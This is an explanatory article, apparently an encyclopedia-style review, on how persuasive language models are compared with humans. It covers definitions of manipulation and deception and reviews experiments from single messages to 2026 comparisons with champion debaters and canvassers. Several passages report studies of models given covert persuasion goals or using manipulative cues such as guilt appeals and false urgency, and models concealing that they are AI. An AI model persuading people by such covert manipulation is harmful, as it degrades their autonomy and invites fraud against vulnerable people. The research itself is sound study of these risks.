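# How persuasive language models are compared with humans, including when they deceive and when they target older adults

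## What persuasion and deception are, and how experiments measure them

Persuasion is communication intended to change another person's beliefs, attitudes or actions without force. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now converse well enough to attempt it. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which a model argues with a person, who then reports an opinion, answers a question or gives away money. In early experiments, models were roughly as persuasive as ordinary people. By 2026, frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. The same ability could help a vaccination campaign or a con artist, and much of the worry is about fraud against older people.

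Three claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence: that models persuade people, that they persuade better than humans do, and that they do so with people who are especially vulnerable. The persuader is the human or model making the argument, and the persuadee is the person whose mind the persuader is trying to change.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, 2024) is a common starting point for defining these terms. It distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which uses threats or other irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change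 someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade the person's decision-making.

Neither definition depends on whether the persuaded person ends up better off. A doctor who terrifies a patient into a sensible operation has still manipulated the patient. An honest argument can also cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded, on good grounds, to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to it. They therefore separate process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the changed belief or action.

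Writers disagree about whether "persuasion" should cover manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also includes deception, building relationships and capturing attention. The broader definition suits experiments better, because most of them measure whether people changed their minds and provide little information about how.

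In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and they measure its propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or a made-up sense of urgency. Efficacy is the change in people's beliefs and behaviour. On questions of public policy, a model explicitly instructed to use the cues did so in 30.3% of its replies, while a model given a covert goal but no such instructions used them in 8.8%. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded on those questions. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a change in belief does not show whether a fair argument or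 a guilt trip caused it, and finding out requires reading the transcripts.

Philosophers have not settled the boundary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most existing accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each family has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, nagging for a new phone looks manipulative even though the teenager doing it tricks nobody, and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking often do not look manipulative even though they appeal to feelings. Many conversations will also mix manipulation with rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session, and they concede that their distinction "is hard to sustain in practice". A workable definition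 is that manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of giving reasons the person can assess.

### Three kinds of deceptive persuasion

Both groups of authors define deception as manipulation that instils false beliefs. But when researchers call persuasion "deceptive", they may mean any of three things.

Deception in persuasion can mean three things. The first is persuasion towards a false conclusion. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, for a persuader who steers a quiz taker to the wrong answer. The second is persuasion by false claims, whether or not the conclusion is true. The third is hiding the persuader's aim or identity, as when a shopping assistant secretly favours one brand or a chatbot poses as a lonely widower. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes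 manipulation from open advocacy by the presence of an undisclosed objective that the user has no reason to suspect.

An invented statistic can support a true conclusion, such as that smoking causes cancer. In the milder condition of Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, the model was given a covert goal but told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. That order is slightly at odds with the covert goal, but the combination separates a hidden aim from deliberate falsehood fairly well.

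A persuader can mislead someone by choosing only true statements, which philosophers call paltering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Her answer is not a lie on the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to disbelieve the statement, and a fact-checker working sentence by sentence would pass it. It still counts as persuasion towards a false conclusion, because it is meant to make John believe that Mary has not seen Valentino.

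Deception is harder to define on policy questions, because they often have no correct answer to lead people away from. A persuader who openly argues for a tax rise and cites only the true facts that support it is engaged in ordinary advocacy. If the persuader presents the same facts as neutral advice, the persuasion is deceptive in the sense that it hides their aim.

Language models often state falsehoods by mistake. A person who sincerely believes a false statement is not lying when making it. El-Sayed and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Shanahan and others, distinguish sincere misconceptions, deliberate falsehoods and false statements made without premeditation or ill will, of which only the deliberate ones would count as deception. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript which of these a model produced, though the persuadee ends up with the same false belief either way. They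 can see what the model claimed and check whether it is true. Saying that a mistaken model persuades by false claims therefore describes its message and leaves open whether it intended to deceive.

Finally, an AI might make an honest argument, with true premises and an open aim, without disclosing that it is an AI. On the traditional definition of lying, this silence is not a lie, but writing "as a mother of two" would add a false claim. How much the concealment matters depends on what the persuadee is relying on. An argument about who really pays a tax is as good from a machine as from an economist, but sympathy, trust and the sense that someone put effort into the reply all depend on who is speaking. Experiments often include this mild concealment. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI, without saying which. If they had said which, any difference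 between the groups would have reflected both the arguments and people's reaction to the label.

### The standard experiment

Most of the studies share one design, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a full, recent example.

The researchers recruited persuadees through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, at about £12 an hour. Each persuadee first rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control group. The conversations took place by text and had a median length of six exchanges and 14 minutes. The chat platform disabled copying and pasting to prevent human persuaders from using a chatbot's text. Afterwards, the persuadee answered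 the same questions again. Simpler studies replace the conversation with a single written message but otherwise use the same design.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference in their second ratings can be attributed to the conversation. The control group accounts for changes that happen without any persuasion, since someone who answers the same question twice in twenty minutes may give two different numbers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, which also accounts for any effect of simply spending time with a chatbot.

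Comparison with a control group does not remove the effect of persuadees guessing that the researchers hope for agreement, because only the persuasive conversation gives them that hint. Hackenburg and colleagues partly checked for this by asking again months later, when politeness should have worn off. Dropouts can also bias the results, because random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay. Between 3.5% and 5% of matched persuadees left before the final measurement, unevenly across groups in two of the four studies, and the authors had to show that the comparison between AI and humans held under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people.

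Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so they cannot search the results afterwards for a comparison that looks favorable. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects compatible with the data. If the range includes zero, there may be no effect.

Control groups differ between experiments. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs a set of cards that argued for one side, as the model did. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided text, which is a harder test than comparing the model with small talk. On health questions, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did, though it may still have persuaded people.

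### What each outcome can show

The most common outcome measure is the shift in attitude on a 0 to 100 scale. It detects small changes and works for questions with no right answer. But it relies on what people say they think, and the average hides how the change is distributed. A mean shift of ten points could come from everyone moving by ten or from one person in five moving by fifty. People can also shift without changing sides. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. Akbulut and colleagues address this by counting flips, which are people who cross the midpoint to the side the persuader argued for.

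A compliance rate is the share of cases in which the person being persuaded acts or answers as the persuader wanted. It is concrete, but it includes people who would have done so anyway. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people working alone got about 70% of the answers right, so when a persuader argues for right answers, high compliance partly reflects what people already knew.

Answer accuracy, the share of correct answers, shows whether persuasion left people better or worse informed. It needs questions with checkable answers, which rules out most of politics. People can also comply more without their accuracy changing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people use an AI prediction to help judge whether a student would pass or whether a person earned above a threshold. Written explanations made people follow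 the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Phishing messages pose as legitimate to get people to click, share data or send money. Researchers usually measure their success by counting clicks. This records what people do, often when they do not know they are being tested. But someone who clicks may not go on to lose money, and the click reveals little about what they believed.

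Donations cost the persuadee money. Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus, so an increase of one percentage point means an average of one extra penny per person. Linch objects that donations of fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real giving. The objection seems right about the size of gifts, but it seems to matter less for comparing persuaders, since humans and AI were both asking for a share of the same £1 bonus. A study of attitudes cannot replace a study of donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

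### From group averages to "better than a human"

Suppose researchers ask 900 people how strongly they agree that their city should close its centre to cars. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group (300 people each) | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: chat about gardening | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| Human persuader | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Model persuader | 40 | 51 | +11 |

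The control group rose by one point although nobody argued with them, so each persuader's effect is the rise in its group minus that point. The model's effect is 11 − 1 = 10 percentage points, and the human's is 6 − 1 = 5. A percentage point (pp) is the unit for differences between percentages or between positions on a 0 to 100 scale. An effect of 10 pp does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed their minds.

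The model's effect is 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points larger than the human's. "Twice as persuasive" would also be accurate, but such ratios get very large when the human effect is small.

If individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 20 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 300 is 1.96 × 20 × √(2/300), or about 3.2 points. The model's effect then has a confidence interval of 6.8 to 13.2 pp, and the human's has one of 1.8 to 8.2 pp. The interval for the difference between the two effects is 1.8 to 8.2 pp, which excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant even though the separate intervals overlap. Comparing persuaders therefore requires an interval for the difference itself, which Hackenburg and colleagues report for each comparison between AI and humans.

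The control group cancels out of that difference, because (11 − 1) − (6 − 1) is the same as 11 − 6. A study without a control group could therefore still show that the model beats the human by 5 pp, but not that the model persuades anyone. If the control group had also risen by 11 points, the model's effect would be zero and the human's would be −5 pp, but the model would still be 5 pp ahead. Without the human group, the researchers would know that the model moves people by 10 pp, but not whether a person would have done better.

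How persuasive a model looks beside humans also depends on which people the study compares it with, known as its human baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues used several baselines, from random Prolific workers to world champion debaters, and the model's margin was different for each. A claim that older adults are easier to persuade requires comparing the model's effect on older persuadees with its effect on younger ones, each measured against a control group of the same age. An experiment with only older adults could show that a model persuades them, but not that they are easier to persuade than younger adults.

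## Models compared with ordinary people

Most early experiments compared models with people hired through Prolific or a similar website. These crowd workers usually write for a few minutes on an assigned topic and earn a flat fee whether or not their argument works. Workers who could win a bonus have a reason to try harder, and political consultants also have years of experience. The same model could therefore beat flat-fee workers and lose to consultants.

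### Single messages

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran one of the earliest comparisons, in late 2022, with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In their first experiment, they had GPT-3 write 50 messages in favour of a total smoking ban in public places. They gave people on Prolific the same instructions, collected 50 messages, and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive one. Each recipient then read one randomly chosen message, while a control group read about an unrelated topic. Compared with the control group, GPT-3's messages raised support for the ban by 3.62 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the human messages raised it by 3.36. In a second experiment, on banning assault weapons, the model's messages raised support by 1.81 points and the human messages by 2.35.

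Neither gap was statistically significant. Because a study can miss a real difference, Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were more than 20 times as likely if models and humans were equally persuasive as if they were not. Still, the confidence interval for the smoking ban runs from 1.6 points in the humans' favour to 2.1 in the model's, which is wide when the whole effect is under four points.

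This comparison used average messages, whereas a campaign would write several and send out the best. Bai and colleagues tried something similar by having 300 people each read five of GPT-3's messages on smoking and pick the most convincing. The chosen messages raised support by 5.04 points. Across both topics, though, choosing messages this way added only 0.94 points to their effect, just short of statistical significance, and the study did not test human messages chosen the same way.

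Laypeople set a fairly low standard for political writing. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) set a higher one by comparing GPT-4 with eight consultants from US political consulting firms. The consultants and GPT-4 wrote messages of under 200 words for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote some of its messages without a role and others after being told to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican. The study tested the messages on 4,955 Americans, about half from each party.

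On average, messages GPT-4 wrote in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than messages in the voice of the other party or messages with no assigned role. This may be because GPT-4 imitated partisans poorly, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

GPT-4 did better against the consultants. When it wasn't given a role, it beat them by 3.01 percentage points when arguing for the statements and by 2.35 when arguing against them. But when it wrote in the voice of the reader's party, it had a clear lead only on the three right-leaning positions, where it beat the consultants by 4.88 to 6.69 points. On the three left-leaning positions, the differences ranged from 1.58 points in the consultants' favour to 1.15 in GPT-4's, and none was significant.

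All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they do not seem to have put less effort into them, but they may well have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs. On left-leaning positions, the consultants and AI were roughly tied. The study had only three consultant messages for each position. With thousands of readers, it could measure precisely how persuasive those 18 messages were, but it is much weaker evidence about consultants in general, who often work in teams and over weeks.

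A third experiment suggests that more capable models have little room to be more persuasive in a single message. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 US adults in spring 2024. None was significantly more persuasive than messages written by human researchers. The frontier models in the test, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), probably a small fraction of their own size. The only feature the researchers measured that predicted persuasiveness was basic competence, meaning whether a message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The frontier models already had the top score for that.

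### Debates with GPT-4

A debater can respond to objections, unlike the writer of a single message. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 Americans on Prolific to debate either GPT-4 or each other (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Their earlier working paper on the same experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives the model version as gpt-4-0613.

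The experiment varied three things at once, which made 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions:

- The opponent was either GPT-4 or a person.
- The opponent either did or did not receive six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
- The topic was one on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions. Examples are keeping the penny in circulation, using animals in research, and considering race in college admissions.

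Each condition had 50 debates. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, and the software then assigned them a side to argue, regardless of their own view. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again. GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage.

The analysis estimated how much other opponents changed the odds that a participant would end up closer to the opponent's side, compared with debates between two people who both lacked personal data.

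| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise of 81.2% multiplies the odds by 1.812, but the number of people persuaded rises by a smaller percentage. Suppose half the people who debate a human end up on the opponent's side of some point on the scale, which is odds of 1. For similar people debating GPT-4 with personal data, the odds would be 1.812, and the share would be 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. If only 20% ended up there after debating a human, the share for GPT-4 would be 31%.

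The paper's other headline figure, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is the same result in another form. If one debate against GPT-4 is paired with one against a person, ignoring ties, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of such pairs. Converting the confidence interval in the same way gives a range of about 56% to 72%. The figure measures how often GPT-4 was more persuasive, not by how much, so Gizmodo misread it when reporting that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive". Salvi called the result "a landslide" in an interview with Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, which is a strong description given that the interval starts at about 56%.

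The experiment had no control group, so it is stronger evidence that GPT-4 outperformed people than that GPT-4 changed minds. Participants spent ten minutes arguing against their opponent's position, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore be that it kept people from persuading themselves of their assigned side. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

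Without personal data, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from a human opponent. This does not show that the two were equal, because the interval runs from a modest disadvantage for GPT-4 to a large lead. GPT-4 won clearly when it had personal data, but showing that the data made the difference requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other. The original paper reported that this comparison was significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error and withdrew the claim. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% rise in odds with personal data, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07).

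The experiment was too small to tell whether personal data helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. News coverage and commentary from before September 2026 usually treat the effect as established. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages customised by a language model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

It is also unclear whether people with strong opinions are harder for GPT-4 to persuade when it has their personal data. On the topics people felt most strongly about, its lead was not significant, but the estimate was still a 64.2% rise in odds. That estimate came from only a third of the debates, and its interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%.

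GPT-4 did well even though about three-quarters of the people who debated it correctly guessed that it was an AI. Participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, but it is unclear whether the belief caused the shift. People may find it less embarrassing to concede a point to a machine, or those who found an argument impressive may have decided that an AI must have written it. Adjusting for these beliefs only slightly reduced the effect of GPT-4 with personal data, to a 70.2% rise in odds.

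### How hard the humans tried

Salvi and colleagues told participants to be as persuasive as possible, but paid them about $3.15 for a median of 16 minutes whether or not they succeeded. Each person debated only once, so they could not improve with practice. Those who received their opponent's personal data got no extra time to think about it, which may be why it did not help them. Part of a model's lead over such people may come from their lack of effort.

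Salvi and colleagues tested one version of this objection, that people argue badly for positions they do not hold, by repeating the analysis with only the human opponents whose assigned side matched their earlier opinion. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive, with odds 122.8% higher, though the interval was wide (6.2% to 367.3%) because few debates remained. Insincerity therefore does not seem to explain the result. The test does not rule out low effort, because people can argue half-heartedly for things they believe.

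Paying people to persuade is a more direct test of whether low motivation explains their results. Bai and colleagues made an early attempt with a $100 prize, but 50 messages competed for it, so an average writer could expect only about $2. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, ran a quiz in which the human persuaders had a financial incentive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still out-persuaded them. In their 2026 study of experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also selected crowd workers by tournament and offered them a prize pool and a bonus for each conversation. Low motivation is a fair criticism of the GPT-4 debates, but it cannot explain every result in which a model came out ahead. Because bonuses increase effort rather than skill, these experiments do not show how models compare with people who are good at persuasion.

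### The average across studies

In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (December 2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined the direct comparisons available by 22 May 2025. From 112 distinct records they kept seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. Three are the studies by Bai and colleagues (policy messages), Salvi and colleagues (debates) and Schoenegger and colleagues (a quiz). The others are Karinshak and colleagues' *Working With AI to Persuade* (2023), Goldstein and colleagues' *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Chu and Liu's *Can AI tell good stories?* (2024), and Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on the danger persuasive chatbots pose to democracies.

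| Study | Model | Format | Topic | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karinshak and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Vaccination | 802 and 443 |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single message | Policy | 600 and 1,008 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Propaganda | 4,116 |
| Chu and Liu | GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 348 and 386 |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 300 and 300 |
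| Schoenegger and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Quiz | 708 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Politics | 3,900 and 4,511 |

The studies measured persuasion on different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g. This is the model's average minus the humans' average, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. The meta-analysis found no detectable difference on average. The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the models would lead by 0.4 points, with an interval from about 1 point behind to 1.9 points ahead. In the preprint, the finding held when Hölbling and colleagues left out any single study and when they included only peer-reviewed work.

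The second statistic, I², shows that 76% of the variation among the estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Models can therefore be clearly more persuasive than people in some settings and clearly less persuasive in others, even though the average difference is near zero. A rough calculation that treats the 12 estimates as equally precise suggests that the true gap in a new study of this kind could plausibly range from g = −0.2 to g = +0.2, or about four points either way on the same scale.

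Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format and the topic explained this variation between studies. None made a significant difference on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. In the combined analysis, conversations favoured the models more than single messages did, and health topics favoured them more than politics.

The combined analysis is too fragile to rely on. It fits six numbers to 12 estimates, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting, where a formula matches the quirks of its data. It also finds that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. The effects of model, format and topic can barely be separated in these studies. Every GPT-3 estimate comes from a single message and every Claude estimate from a conversation. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were all about politics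 and its single messages were all about health.

The average is also weak evidence about current models. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven come from single messages, where better models seem to gain least. The newest model in the pool is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nothing released after May 2025 could have been included. The average also doesn't compare models with any one kind of person, because it combines amateurs trying to win a prize in Bai and colleagues' study, debaters paid a flat fee in Salvi and colleagues' study, and professional propagandists in Goldstein and colleagues' study.

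## Models compared with champion debaters, canvassers and fundraisers

Most of the people in those comparisons had no special talent for persuasion. Competitive debaters are a harder test because they train for years to win arguments. In their review of earlier work, Hackenburg and colleagues note that in 2021 IBM's Project Debater, which was built to debate, still could not match the rhetorical performance of professional debaters.

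### Llama 3.1 against experienced debaters

General-purpose language models caught up within a few years. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, against 20 experienced debaters. In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion and an audience decides who won. The study included 100 such debates, each with six turns. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were, naming a winner and scoring the performances from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

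The model won 256 of the 500 individual verdicts (51.2%). The margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points even if all the verdicts were independent, so the model and the debaters were roughly even. The model ranked sixth out of 21 by average score, ahead of 15 of the humans, but the exact rank means little because each human took part in only about five debates.

Raters generally gave Llama higher scores than the humans for aspects of presentation such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same scores for convincingness, evidence and originality.

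These raters judged who won a debate, whereas most persuasion experiments measure changes in attitude. A rater can pick a side as the winner while still disagreeing with it. Belluzzo and colleagues did find that raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked, whether that was the model or the human. But the raters were onlookers, so the study does not show whether Llama could have changed the mind of someone arguing back.

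### The 2026 experiments with experts

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that directly, with stronger models. Their paper, which first appeared in June 2026 and was revised in November, reports four preregistered studies run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 conversations. The persuaders were 295 humans and six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4.20 from xAI. The first three studies measured attitudes on the 0 to 100 scale, and the fourth measured donations.

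Each of the ten policy positions had a drawback. For example, persuaders had to argue for returning artefacts such as the Parthenon Marbles even though this would harm British museums and tourism, or for raising the state pension age even though more people with tough jobs would have to work for longer. The debaters voted for the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other persuaders argued for the same ten. This probably favoured the debaters a little, although a position that is easy for a debater to defend may also be easy for an AI.

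The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. They did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They also did not ask persuadees to guess, because most took part more than once and the question could have affected later conversations. It is therefore unknown how many recognised the AI. Most participants in the debates with GPT-4 did recognise it.

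Repeat participation also complicates the statistics. Persuadees had 2.7 conversations each on average, and persuaders had many more. Two conversations with the same stubborn persuadee provide less information than two with different people, so treating all conversations as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. The analysis of attitudes therefore estimates how persuasive each persuader tends to be and how easily each persuadee tends to be persuaded. It also adjusts for the issue, the persuadee's first rating and their number of previous conversations.

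### Four groups of human persuaders

The attitude studies compared the AI with four groups of people, who differed in skill, pay and preparation. The last two columns show, in percentage points, each group's effect compared with the control group and the AI's lead over each of the four groups.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
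| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

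The AI's effect equals a group's effect plus the AI's lead over that group, and it comes to about 13 points in every row. The random laypeople's effect was a little over a third of that, and the debaters' was almost two-thirds.

The random laypeople were Prolific workers chosen to be representative of the UK population, and they resemble the human baseline in many of the earlier studies. The selected laypeople also came from Prolific, but were chosen through a separate three-week tournament. In it, 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations, and the most persuasive advanced through four rounds. The researchers then invited roughly the top 10%. The idea came from forecasting tournaments, in which some amateurs, known as superforecasters, consistently predict events better than their peers.

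The tournament winners were clearly more persuasive than random workers, so some crowd workers can outperform the ones used as a baseline in earlier experiments. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to talent, because the winners also had more practice and much better incentives. Besides the prizes, the selected laypeople and the debaters earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. A persuader who matched the AI would have averaged £15, and the debaters averaged about £8.50.

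All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they had competed for 8.9 years on average. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited them because conversations dense with facts had worked well in earlier research, and competitive debaters practise marshalling facts quickly. They beat the selected laypeople by only about a point. Some of their skill may not carry over to a text chat with someone who disagrees with them, because debaters usually speak and try to impress judges.

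The chat platform may also have held the humans back. Human persuaders could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message live. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people who would otherwise have pasted in prepared answers, presumably including debaters with eight hours of research notes. Tiredness does not seem to have mattered, since persuaders who held many conversations in a row did not get worse.

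The canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, which is more surprising because they worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They were the least prepared of the three groups that competed for the large prizes, with a week's notice, no paid research and no practice on the platform. Their experience was in fundraising, but these conversations were about subjects such as the monarchy and assisted suicide. They were also typing, whereas canvassers normally talk to people face to face, where tone of voice and a friendly manner can help.

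It is unknown how much less persuasive the canvassers were because they had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video political messages were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which adding good, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. These results suggest that the loss may be small for people in general, but they are weaker evidence about canvassers, who may be unusually good at the parts of conversation that text removes. The study supports the conclusion that the AI is better than canvassers at arguing about policy by text, but it does not show which would be more persuasive on a doorstep.

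### How far the lead extends

The AI converted more opponents than the humans did, so its average lead of five or six points did not come only from nudging people who already agreed. Among persuadees who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. Across all the human groups, the AI's advantage in converting opponents was 16.5 percentage points (interval 12.9 to 20.1).

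The AI's lead was also larger among people who initially agreed less. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement (the level a quarter of persuadees fell below) and 3.7 at the 75th. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since someone who starts at 85 out of 100 can rise by at most 15 points. The lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

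The AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also grouped the people being persuaded by 14 characteristics, covering demographics (including age), politics and psychological traits. The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups.

The AI's advantage may depend on paying the people it tried to persuade. They could leave after the second exchange, but they had volunteered for a study and had a reason to stay and read. The AI wrote much longer replies than the humans, and somebody earning £12 an hour may read a long reply that a voter would ignore. Hackenburg and colleagues say that sustained text conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Getting someone to stop and talk is a large part of a canvasser's job, but neither the humans nor the AI had to do it in this study.

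### Coaching the debaters

In board games, human players have improved by studying programs that beat them. If persuasion works in the same way, the AI's lead could shrink as people copy its methods. In the second study, 43 of the 56 debaters returned and used a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. With it they could:

- talk to the AI and read the instructions the researchers had given it;
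- reread their own conversations from the first study, marked with how far each one had moved the persuadee;
- pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place.

The marked conversations gave the debaters their first feedback on how persuasive they were, since even the practice conversations in the first study had included no feedback. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then argued the same issues again, for the same prizes and bonus formula. By then they had done about 16 hours of paid preparation in total.

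Their messages did get longer, by an average of 9.8 words (19%), and they made 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase. This implies they went from about three claims to between four and five, still far fewer than the AI made.

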